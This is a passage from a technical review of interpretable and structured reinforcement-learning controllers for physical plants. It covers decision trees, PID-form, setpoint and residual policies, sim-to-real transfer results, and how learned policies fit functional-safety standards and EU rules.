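In a more recent hardware trial from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning...*, 2024) reproduced the electrical circuits of four houses. Each had a real battery and solar panels, while electric heaters imitated the household's consumption and a charging car. A controller set the power of the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes.

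The team compared decision trees with simple fixed rules, MPC and a reinforcement-learning policy. The controllers switched houses every day over 48 test days, so that each ran every house for the same number of days. A search program found the trees by trying a million candidates per training run in a simulator with data from January to March. The trial ran from April to June.

The trees, the fixed rules and MPC came within 0.6% of each other on cost. The reinforcement-learning policy cost about 25% more, but it was still learning during the trial, so this is weak evidence about how trees compare with fully trained neural policies. The trial shows that small trees can control real equipment about as well as MPC, but they saved nothing compared with the fixed rules, which needed no training.

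The decision trees for house 1 are easy to read. The controller charges the battery when electricity is close to its cheapest price of the day. Otherwise, it uses the battery to store surplus solar power and cover the house's own demand. It charges the car at high power when the battery is nearly full. If the battery isn't nearly full, it charges the car at medium power before 15:30 and at low power after that.

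The battery tree for house 3 was just as clear. It used the battery for the house's own demand until midnight, then charged it until 15:00. Ruddick and colleagues explain that this could make sense in winter, when the panels produce little, but in spring it meant buying power that the panels would soon have supplied. They calculated afterwards that the ordinary battery rule would have saved €10.50, about 6% of the trees' total cost, and put the trees ahead of the fixed rules. The tree made the problem easy to explain, but the team published the explanation only in its analysis of the results.

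The simple controllers, trees and fixed rules, also needed fewer live inputs, which let them avoid the software errors that raised MPC's cost. MPC cost €172.80 in the trial and €157.80 in simulation, and about half of that gap came from errors such as solar readings reaching the forecaster in the wrong order. One tree input, the car's charge level, was also wrong, at 100 times too low for the first few days, but this affected only one charging session.

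Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, repeats the conclusion that the trees performed worse on the equipment than in simulation because their training data was unrepresentative. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) proposes trees for controlling heat pumps. *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (2026) trains trees to control heat pumps, water heaters and car chargers in simulated homes.

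### Verification, jumps and retuning

Small trees can be very easy to verify. The two-branch tank tree uses only the two commands from the first section's safety proof. One never lowers the level, the other never raises it, and neither changes it by more than 0.1 m per step, so the tank stays within its limits if the model is exact.

The same tree would be a poor controller. At a steady demand of 0.02 m³/s, the level rises and falls by 5 cm, and the valve changes position every 10 seconds. More leaves make the jumps between valve positions smaller, but a tree needs 41 leaves to imitate the gentle policy in steps of 0.001 m³/s, while the formula needs five symbols. Marton and colleagues also warn that trees may not be ideal where the task follows physical relationships. Jumps matter less in supervisory control, where a leaf can select a mode and local loops carry it out smoothly. The house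 batteries worked this way when they covered the house's own demand.

A formula also has to be small for people to read it. The Industrial Benchmark has 180 inputs (six measurements over 30 time steps), yet genetic programming found good formulas with a total complexity of 21 to 29 for all three commands combined. Such short formulas work when a few inputs contain most of the information. If each of TCV's 92 magnetic measurements mattered, even a plain weighted sum would have a complexity of 367 for each of the 19 coil commands.

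Decision trees can also grow large. According to Marton and colleagues, VIPER's trees have about 1,000 nodes (tests and leaves together) and are more useful for systematic verification than for reading, while SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), one of the learned policies for a building's battery required a deeper tree, although the battery could only charge, discharge or wait.

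Retuning is the least tested benefit. Neither the Siemens team nor the Brussels team reports retuning a learned rule on the equipment. If the one-step tank policy oscillates on the real tank, an engineer can halve its gain and adjust the constant, which turns 0.26 − 0.2h into the gentle policy. No single weight in a neural network can be changed to the same effect.

### Can people find faults by reading?

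Most user studies ask people to predict what a controller will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people this task with a tree, a list of rules and a small network. In a study of 231 people, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that participants made more correct predictions with trees than with written descriptions. However, they preferred an improved version of the text, and those with little computing experience also made better predictions with it. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports that people given logic rules extracted from robot policies answered better than chance, but it calls for more rigorous studies.

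A reader who can predict a controller's output may still miss its faults. Anyone can work out from the formula that the one-step tank policy commands 0.03 m³/s at 1.15 m without noticing that it will oscillate if the inflow arrives late. Seeing the problem requires knowing about the delay, which is not in the formula.

Two studies asked people to find faults by examining a program's behaviour or planning rather than reading a controller's rule. Participants in *ASQ-IT* (2023) searched for video clips of simulated drivers with deliberate faults, including one that tried to hit other cars. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), experts found real bugs in a game-playing program by inspecting the possible futures it had evaluated. The explanations could cover thousands of futures, and the paper cautions that other teams may not know where to look.

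Marton and colleagues found a fault in a learned controller by reading it. They had trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but they saw from reading it that it only followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava, and had not learned to look for the goal. As they expected, it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the changed grids.

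The grid was designed to expose this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for. A fairer test would give engineers controllers, some with deliberate faults. Half the engineers would read the rules, and the other half would see only simulated runs. The test should count false alarms as well as faults found, because an engineer who wrongly changes the plus sign in the cart-pole formula does more harm than one who never reads the formula.

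## Does building in familiar control structure help transfer?

Engineers can also keep the neural network but limit what it decides. It might only tune a PID controller, choose the controller's setpoint or add a correction to its output. Engineers can then interpret the structure around the network, though not the network itself, and apply some of classical control theory.

In the table, r is the setpoint, y is the measurement and e = r − y is the error. Σe is the accumulated error, Δe is the latest change in e, and x is everything the network receives as input.

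| Design | Control law | What an engineer can inspect | What classical theory still covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-form policy | u = K_p e + K_i Σe + K_d Δe | The whole rule | The whole loop, as for any PID controller |
| Gain policy | The same law, with gains K(x) from a network | The chosen gains and their limits | Each fixed set of gains, but not the changes between them |
| Setpoint policy | r = π(x), u = C(r, y) | Each requested setpoint and the controller C that follows it | The lower loop at a constant setpoint |
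| Residual policy | u = C(x) + π(x) | The base controller C and the size of the correction π | The base controller's tolerance of disturbances, if the correction has a limit |

### Training a PID controller by reward

In a PID-form policy, training sets only three gains. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) finds them with a simple random search. In *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design* (2022), Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues first train a more flexible policy with PILCO, the model-learning method from the Pendubot experiments, and then convert it into PID gains. They tested the resulting controller only on a simulated cart-pole.

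A controller with only three gains can't respond to a quirk of the simulator at one particular level and speed, but its gains can still be wrong for the real plant. On the water tank, the one-step policy's gain of 0.2 works best in a simulator without a delay, but when the inflow is delayed, the level settles only for gains below 0.2. An engineer who knows about the delay can immediately compare the learned gain with this limit, which would be much harder with a neural network.

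This design has also been used on physical process equipment. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes a two-tank system in which a PID controller takes the place of the policy network and controls the inflow, while a learning program on a PC updates the PID gains. The survey cites six works with tests on physical systems and notes that such work tends to involve PID tuning or problems with few states and actions. PID-form policies may therefore have done well on hardware partly because the tasks were easier.

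### Letting a network choose the gains

Engineers have long used gain scheduling, which adjusts a controller's gains as operating conditions change. A gain policy uses a neural network to make these adjustments.

Limits on the gains can sometimes guarantee stability whatever the network outputs. Suppose the network can set the proportional gain K anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 at each step. On the tank without a delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5K, which is between 0.25 and 0.75. The error therefore shrinks for every sequence of gains, as long as the valve stays within its range.

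More complicated plants rarely allow such a short proof. Changing the gains quickly can destabilise a plant that each set of gains would stabilise alone, just as alternating between two good controllers can. Changing the integral gain can also make the command jump. Suppose a tank's valve delivers 80% of the commanded flow, and the integral term K_i Σe supplies the extra 0.005 m³/s of command needed to compensate. If the network doubles K_i, the term jumps to 0.01 m³/s and the level rises by 2 cm in the next step. Summing K_i e over time, instead of summing e and then multiplying by K_i, avoids this jump.

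*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids rapid gain changes by choosing one set of gains for a whole run. If the running score becomes worse than a chosen multiple of a benchmark, the program restores the baseline gains. Despite the method's name, this fallback acts only after performance has deteriorated, so it works only if the baseline gains can still recover the plant.

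The best hardware test of a gain policy comes from a hydraulic test bench. Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, built the plant's physics into the control law. Their controller sets the valve current

u = (ḟ_r + K_p e + K_i ∫e dt − h)/g,

where ḟ_r is the rate of change of the desired force, h is the modelled effect of the piston's motion and g is the modelled effect of the valve. If the model is exact, h and g cancel and leave ė = −K_p e − K_i ∫e dt, which is stable for any fixed positive gains. If the valve has only 80% of its modelled effect, a fifth of the piston's effect remains. The policy adjusts K_p and K_i to cope with such errors.

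Maitan and colleagues trained one policy on a neural-network model of the actuator and another directly on the hardware. The model was far more accurate than the physics equations, with a normalised force error of 0.0006 compared with 0.57, but the hardware-trained policy still tracked forces better than both the simulation-trained policy and fixed gains. The familiar structure evidently did not remove the need for hardware data. The simulation-trained policy may have done worse because the team recorded the model's training data under a stable controller, so the data would contain little about gains close to instability.

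During hardware training, a filter corrected commands that could have made nearby trajectories drift apart. The filter reduced chattering and instability, but it does not prove stability because its test relies on a learned function and checks only the direction of the force error. Robustness under extreme conditions remained a problem.

### The fuzzy PID proposal

A gain policy could in principle work across different machines. *Adaptive PID Control for Robotic Systems via Hierarchical Meta-Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2025) trains a network to predict PID gains from a robot's mass, dimensions and friction. A second policy adjusts the gains during operation. Wu and Yu revised the paper in January 2026 as *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning*. Fuzzy gain scheduling selects gains using rules that an engineer can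 read to see when and why the gains change.

All results in the original version come from a simulator. On a simulated robot arm, the second policy cut the average joint error from 7.51 to 6.26 degrees. One joint, whose error fell from 12.36 to 2.42 degrees, accounts for 88% of that reduction. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average error stayed at 5.91 degrees.

When the arm carried a payload, the average error fell 8%, from 67 to 62 degrees, but an arm that misses its target angles by 62 degrees is not under useful control. The adjustment rule also needs a cap on the gains themselves, because it can change a gain by up to 20% at a time, and ten increases in a row could multiply the gain by six. The method has not been tested on hardware, so it is a proposal for tuning controllers and not yet evidence that fuzzy PID improves transfer.

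### Holding a network near measured gains

A network can also produce the command directly, with training that keeps its behaviour close to a simple controller's. Kawachi (2025) tried this in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* on a small two-wheeled balancing robot whose 110:1 gearbox adds friction and other effects that are hard to simulate.

Kawachi first tuned a proportional controller by trial and error on the real robot. This controller computes the wheel force as a weighted sum of position, speed, tilt and tilt rate, with its gains as the weights. The tilt-rate gain worked from about 1.3 up to a limit somewhere between 2 and 3, and Kawachi chose 1.6.

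The next step was to train a neural network with memory in simulation. The network's sensitivity to an input s is ∂f/∂s, the change in its output force f per unit change in s. The training program added the penalty

¼ Σ |average of ∂f/∂s − k_s|,

where k_s is the gain found on the hardware and the sum covers the four inputs. The network could still respond nonlinearly, but a simulator that rewarded unrealistically high gains now had to overcome the penalty.

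A second network, trained with domain randomisation but without the penalty, reached almost the same error in simulation. Its average sensitivity to the tilt rate varied between about 1 and 4, while the penalised network's stayed below 2. On the robot, the network without the penalty oscillated about five times a second. The penalised network and the proportional controller settled much as they had in simulation.

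Domain randomisation may have contributed to the problem by making some training cases too easy. Kawachi found that the network without the penalty performed best with a total mass of around 2 kg, although the real robot was modelled at 0.4 kg and the training masses never exceeded 0.8 kg. Near the real robot's mass, the network was close to the edge of its stable region.

The penalty may not explain the whole difference in this comparison, because the penalised network also received the simulated plant's parameters as inputs. For the real robot, Kawachi chose friction values outside the training range because they gave the best robustness in simulation. Each controller also had its own correction factor for the motor, so the networks did not transfer without adjustment. For the same requested force, the oscillating network drove the motor only 60% as hard as the proportional controller did,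 so poor calibration of its output is unlikely to explain the oscillation.

The penalty also applies to the average gain. A tank policy with a gain of 0 at half the levels and 0.2 at the other half would have the same average as the gentle policy, but could still oscillate at the levels where its gain is 0.2. Kawachi reports that it took a few training runs to get a stable network, which only matched the well-tuned proportional controller. In simulation the network tolerated a wider range of masses, which would be a reason to prefer it, but the hardware experiments didn't test this.

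### Choosing setpoints for an existing loop

A setpoint policy chooses targets for a controller that engineers already understand, and that controller drives the actuators. A classical result shows that a proportional-derivative (PD) controller with gravity compensation brings a robot arm's joints to any constant target. The result doesn't cover a policy that moves the target in response to the arm's motion.

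In the tank example, suppose the gentle controller follows a setpoint r, and the policy chooses r = 1.2 + (1.2 − h), where h is the level. At a level of 1.15 m, the policy sets r to 1.25 m, so the controller acts on an error of 10 cm instead of 5 cm and commands an inflow of 0.03 m³/s. The policy and controller together have a gain of 0.2, the same as the one-step policy. With delayed inflow, the level then oscillates forever, although the gentle controller is stable at every constant setpoint.

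Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, found a similar problem on a seven-joint robot arm. Their policies sent joint targets 50 times a second to a PD controller that ran 1,000 times a second. They tested 49 combinations of stiffness (the proportional gain) and damping (the derivative gain), and for each combination they recalibrated the simulator and retrained the policy.

They then compared the arm's movements with simulated ones from the same starting position. The trajectory error is the sum of the squared differences in joint position and speed, averaged over 30 real runs for each combination.

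| Task | Stiff, heavily damped gains | All other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reach joint angles | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Reach joint angles, with domain randomisation | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Reach a hand position and orientation | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The stiff, heavily damped settings transferred worst in all three cases, mainly because the arm oscillated at high frequency. The PD controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, and the arm oscillated only when the policy was in the loop. These errors measure how closely the arm followed its simulated path, not how often it completed the task.

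Calibration did not reveal the problem with stiff, heavily damped gains. When the arm followed smooth test movements, the simulator matched it best at these gains, with an error more than ten times lower than at others. Bronars and colleagues suggest that these gains hide the effects of friction and flexibility during smooth movements. When a policy reacts to noise, the same gains turn small changes in the target into large torques. The simulator also updated its physics only 100 times a second, which may have made the stiff gains harder to reproduce.

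High damping can help in some settings. For a simple joint with random, independent errors in its target, Bronars and colleagues show that the variance of its position is σ²K_p/(2K_d), where σ² measures the size of the target errors, so doubling the damping gain K_d halves the variance. But when a policy reacts to the arm's movement, its errors aren't independent, because each error affects the next measurement and therefore the next target.

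Across all the gain settings, 21.8% of runs ended in jitter when the policy set joint targets 100 times a second, compared with 5.0% at 10 times a second. On a plant, this favours a supervisory policy that acts much more slowly than the loops beneath it. Small setpoint changes and accurate tracking also help under the cascade theorem described earlier, but stiffer gains that improve tracking can make the full loop oscillate if the simulator omits a delay or sensor noise.

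Some designs also replace the lower loop with a learned policy. The 2024 survey describes a process in which one learned policy optimises the recovery rate while another controls the level of the boundary between two layers of material. The system is laid out like a conventional plant, but engineers can't rely on the stability of a classical controller in the lower layer because there isn't one.

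### Adding a correction to a base controller

A residual policy adds a learned correction to a controller that already works to some degree, so the network has less to learn. If the correction is strictly limited, engineers can treat it as a disturbance.

Suppose the tank's base controller has a gain of 0.05, and the network may add or remove at most 0.002 m³/s. The correction can then move the level by at most 1 cm per step. At steady demand, the level ends up within 4 cm of the setpoint whatever the network does, and the same bound holds if inflow arrives one step late. Without a limit on the correction, the network could completely override the base controller, and this bound would no longer hold.

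A base controller helps when it works on the real plant, but if it works only on the model, the combined policy can inherit its faults. For example, a base controller with a gain of 0.2 is already perfect on a simulated tank without a delay, but the level oscillates on the real tank. The network could in principle learn to cancel half the base command, but the simulator provides no training signal for that correction.

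The clearest contrary evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, whose residual policies crashed on the real quadrotor, as described earlier. On the cart-pole, their linear base controller made simulated training easier for reinforcement learning, where 5 of 10 residual policies passed the safety test compared with 1 of 10 plain ones. The team then chose the best-scoring policy of each type and started the real cart 28 cm from its target:

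| Policy on the real cart-pole | 50 commands a second | 100 commands a second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, evolution strategy | Stable | Stable |
| Residual, evolution strategy | Slight oscillation | Sustained oscillation |
| Plain, reinforcement learning | None passed the simulated test | Severe instability |
| Residual, reinforcement learning | Persistent oscillation | Stronger oscillation |

(An evolution strategy improves a network by trying random changes to its weights.)

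Cao and colleagues conclude, mainly about the quadrotor, that residual policies are more sensitive to model mismatch because they rely on a base controller designed on an approximate model. This reliance probably explains the cart-pole oscillations too, but they didn't test that by changing the base controller. One policy of each type at each rate is also too few to show how often residual policies fail.

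The result doesn't rule out adding a learned correction (a residual policy) to a plant's existing controller. A PID controller that engineers have tuned on site already reflects the plant's real delays and valve behavior, unlike a linear controller computed from a model. The combination still needs testing wherever the correction takes the plant outside its usual operating range.

### Readability or fewer ways to go wrong?

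The evidence suggests that restricting a controller helps transfer more than making it readable. Neither of Kawachi's two networks was readable, but the one with restricted sensitivities transferred better. The PD controller on the robot arm was equally readable at all 49 settings, but some settings transferred much worse than others. On the cart-pole, the residual policies contained a readable controller, yet they did worse than plain networks when both were trained with an evolution strategy. When both were trained with reinforcement learning, the residual policies did better but still oscillated.

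The restriction also has to suit the real plant. Kawachi's target gains came from the robot itself, whereas Cao and colleagues' base controller came from an approximate model. A readable structure can help engineers find a good restriction, because they can tune a proportional controller by hand and use its gains as a reference for a network. But a tight restriction may keep the network from improving much on the simple controller, as Kawachi's result suggests.

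None of these experiments separates the two explanations cleanly. A better test would be to train a PID controller and a neural network on the same simulator, with the same limits on how strongly each can react to its measurements, and then run both on the same plant. If they transferred equally well, the limits would be the likely explanation. If the PID controller did better, that would be evidence that its simple form also helps.

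## How do these methods fit industrial safety rules?

A plant operator has to fit any learned policy into the site's existing safety rules. These rules concern functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

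### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They work out what could go wrong in the plant, how often and with what consequences, then compare each risk with what the site can tolerate. The main guidance on AI in this field, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, repeats the usual advice to reduce a risk first by changing the design, then by adding protective devices, and only then by relying on information for users.

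Safety functions belong to the second step. A safety function brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, in one specific hazardous event. For an overflow of the water tank, the safety function is to shut the inlet when the level reaches the hard limit. It needs the float switch, some logic and a valve.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below and has two scales. At SIL 2:

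- a function that the plant needs at most once a year may fail in 0.1% to 1% of the cases where it has to act;
- a function that the plant needs more often, or continuously, may have between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is one in 114 to 1,140 years.

These figures mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Design errors and software bugs cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The standards try to prevent these through rules on how engineers specify, build and test the system. A badly trained policy also causes systematic failures, so a hardware calculation can't account for them.

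IEC 61511 also separates protection from ordinary control, and it limits how much engineers may trust an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the safety standard. They may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. If they put a protective function in it, they may claim that the function reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. A learned policy would normally run in the ordinary control system.

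### Why a test certificate is not an integrity level

After 688 simulated runs without a violation, an engineer can state with 99.9% confidence that a policy breaks a limit in at most 1% of runs. The upper end of SIL 2 is also 1%, but that percentage measures how often the protection fails to respond when the controller causes trouble.

Comparing them first requires the number of runs:

| Runs of the policy | Most violations per year, on average | Most violations per hour, on average |
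|---|---|---|
| One a day | 3.65 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One a week | 0.52 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One a year, such as an annual start-up | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

It also requires a hazard model, which connects violations to harm. Suppose the tank holds a toxic liquid, the site's limit is one overflow in 5,000 years, and every violation causes an overflow unless the float switch acts. The overflow rate is then the rate of violations multiplied by the probability that the switch function fails.

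| Controller | Violations per year | Highest tolerable failure probability of the switch function | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, at the 10⁻⁵ limit | 0.088 | 0.23% | SIL 2 |
| Learned, one run a week | 0.52 | 0.038% | SIL 3 |

Replacing the controller would therefore raise the protection the tank needs by one level, although the tank has not changed. With daily runs, the plant could need the switch more than once a year, so engineers would have to use the per-hour scale.

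The policy may be much safer than its certificate shows, but engineers can claim only what their evidence supports. To match the conventional controller's 10⁻⁵ per hour, they would have to show that the probability of a violation in a day-long run is at most 0.024%. At 99.9% confidence, that takes about 28,800 runs without a violation, or 79 years on the plant. A simulator could complete the runs much faster, but its own error would also have to be well below 0.024%.

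The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 unchanged in 2024 and has published the full text. The report describes the same approach of deriving the amount of testing from a target failure rate. It also recommends testing rare but serious events more often than they occur in real runs. Engineers who do this have to reweight the results before quoting a failure rate. For example, if a gauge dropout occurs in one real run in 1,000 but one test run in ten, each failure in a dropout run should count as a hundredth of a failure.

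### Can a safety filter count as a safety function?

A filter that keeps the tank from overflowing has the purpose of a safety function. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, examine whether it could also meet the standards. They calculate risk as a product of four factors:

rate of severe harm = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

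| Factor | Meaning | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| R | How often the controller behaves dangerously | 10 excessive commands a year |
| P₁ | Chance that this leads to a critical event | 0.5 |
| P₂ | Chance that nothing brings the event under control | 1 without a filter |
| P₃ | Chance that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm | 0.1 |

In this example, severe harm occurs 0.5 times a year without a filter. The filter reduces P₂. If it failed in one of every 100 critical events, the rate would fall to 0.005 a year.

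Hess and colleagues argue that a filter could reduce P₂ to zero only if engineers know the limits and disturbances completely and measure the state accurately. On a real plant, Hess and colleagues expect the filter to reduce P₂, but not to zero.

The policy and the filter can also fail together if they share a sensor. If the tank's gauge sticks at a low reading, the policy keeps filling the tank and the filter permits it, because both rely on that reading. If one critical event in ten starts this way, P₂ is at least 0.1, however reliable the filter's software is. Multiplying the policy's failure rate by a filter failure rate measured with a working gauge would leave out these shared failures.

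A model error, like the one with the tank's faulty valve, can make the filter fail every time the same conditions recur. In those conditions, P₂ is close to 1.

To claim a filter as a safety function, engineers would have to verify every part it relies on:

| Part | What engineers have to show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The plant stays within the stated errors and disturbances | The valve passes more water than the margin allows |
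| Safe set | It is invariant, even after numerical errors | A coarse grid marks an unsafe state as safe |
| Solver | It always returns a valid command or a safe default | It stops before finding a solution |
| Sensors | Their errors stay within a bound, or the filter detects the fault | The gauge sticks |
| Timing | The slowest calculation finishes within the control period | The command arrives late |
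| Backup action and actuator | They work from every state at the edge of the safe set | The valve that caused the problem won't close |

Formal proofs are an advantage because IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, especially at higher integrity levels. But Hess and colleagues warn that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller. They leave open whether a filter would reduce the total work compared with established procedures. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't report a certified filter on a plant.

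A simple barrier condition, like the tank's, could plausibly run on a separate safety controller with its own gauge and shut-off valve. A predictive filter would be much harder to qualify because it has to solve an optimisation problem on time at every step. Most process plants could more realistically run the filter in the ordinary control system and keep the interlock separate. Under IEC 61511, engineers could then claim at most the tenfold risk reduction, and only if the filter were independent of whatever caused the problem.

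### Can the policy stay outside the safety claim?

If the interlock provides all the protection that the hazard analysis requires, engineers may not need to prove that the policy is safe. But the policy can still affect how often the plant relies on the interlock. TR 5469 proposes an example scheme with four levels of use:

| Level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | No |
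| B | A tool for developing that system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because of separation and limits on its behaviour | Possible |

One of its examples of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs its safety system. A tank-control policy that can raise the liquid to the float switch fits that description, even if the policy isn't connected to the switch.

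The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I fits existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III, so the difference between levels C and D matters a great deal for them. A class III policy has no recognised route to acceptance at level C, but at level D engineers can apply existing standards whatever the class.

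A fixed limiter between a policy and the plant could help move the policy from C to D. For example, engineers could restrict the policy's setpoints to a band in which the local loops keep the tank level away from the float switch. They would then have to verify the limiter and the local loops instead of the network.

Aviation has a published standard for a similar arrangement, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers aircraft with functions, including machine learning, that have not been certified by the usual methods. Like the Simplex architecture, it uses a monitor, a switch and a fallback, which it calls a recovery function. It also adds an input manager that checks incoming data. All four components must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the learned function need not.

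The ASTM practice counts any violation of the predefined bounds as a failure of the runtime-assurance system. It covers only problems that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. ASTM lists as a benefit that engineers can upgrade the unassured function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

ASTM developed the practice for uncrewed aircraft, and it doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software. Finding a recovery action may be easier for a process plant, because a plant can often shut down and an aircraft in flight can't. But some shutdowns are themselves hazardous, and a plant's hazard analysis has to include them.

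### What current standards and laws add

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it. A planned ISO/IEC series, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to add requirements. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The coverage of conventional safety functions is the most relevant to a learned controller behind an interlock.

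CISA and its partner agencies warn that attackers could manipulate an AI system's data, model or deployment software to bypass safety measures, a threat that ordinary failure rates don't cover. If the same network account can replace the policy and change the filter's limits, the filter isn't independent of the policy. The agencies also note that regulators may require an audit trail of AI decisions, which can be hard to produce. For a supervisory policy, a log of inputs, requested and applied setpoints, and software versions would be a reasonable start.

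The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function.

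A learned pressure alarm in a water network would therefore probably be high-risk. There is a good argument that a policy that only lowers a heating network's fuel costs is not high-risk if an independent interlock prevents harm. That argument is weaker if a bad setpoint could injure someone before the interlock acts.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet requirements including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

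The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has specific rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must have an independent body assess them. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct it to keep it safe. It also has to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. These rules clearly cover a safety function that keeps learning in operation, but it is less clear whether they cover a network that engineers trained once and then froze. A policy that performs no safety function isn't subject to the assessment rule, even if it controls a machine.

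### An outline safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a supervisory policy might choose the supply temperature of a heating network every three minutes. A fixed limiter keeps the setpoint between 65 and 80 °C and allows it to change by at most 1 °C at a time. Conventional loops control the boiler and pumps, and an interlock with its own sensor cuts off the heat at 95 °C. The main claim of the safety case would be that the policy doesn't raise the risk of dangerous overheating above the level the site tolerates.

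| Supporting claim | Evidence | After retraining | After a plant modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards the policy can cause | Hazard analysis covering wrong, frozen, late and oscillating setpoints | Review if the inputs, outputs or task changed | Repeat for the affected equipment |
| The interlock cuts off the heat in time | Failure calculations and regular tests of the sensor, logic and shut-off valve | Still valid | Repeat if the heat source or interlock changed |
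| No permitted sequence of setpoints drives the network to the interlock | Proof for the limiter and local loops, with measured model errors | Still valid, because it covers every policy | Repeat |
| The fallback takes over when the policy fails | Tests with a stopped program, frozen readings and late commands | Repeat the tests that involve the policy | Repeat |
| The running policy is the approved one | Version records, restricted access and logs | Approve and record the new version | Still valid if the computers and network are unchanged |
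| The network still operates within the assumed conditions | Prediction errors, fallback events and interlock trips | Check that the monitors still suit the policy | Set new alarm limits from new data |

The third claim determines how much work retraining takes. If engineers can prove it for every permitted sequence of setpoints, they can replace the policy without repeating the proof. Checking each constant setpoint isn't enough, because a policy that keeps moving the setpoint can make a stable loop oscillate.

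If no such proof is possible, the claim has to rest on statistical tests of one policy, and every new version needs a new test. If the policy is retrained monthly and each version is tested at 99.9% confidence, the combined risk of a false approval could reach 1.2% a year. A policy that learned continuously would never be the version that engineers had tested. TR 5469 warns that continued learning undermines earlier verification because the system's behaviour gradually drifts.

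Modifying the plant can invalidate more of the safety case than retraining the policy does. Suppose the operator installs a boiler with twice the power but leaves the policy unchanged. The water heats faster, and heat stored in the boiler may push the water further past 95 °C after the interlock acts. All the evidence for the interlock, the limiter and the fallback has to be redone. Retuning a local loop is a smaller change, but it also affects the proof of the third claim.

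Operating records can show that the case is wrong. If engineers assumed one interlock trip every 11 years, two trips in the first year would have only about a 0.4% chance of happening. The operator should then return the network to the fixed rules until engineers have found which assumption failed.
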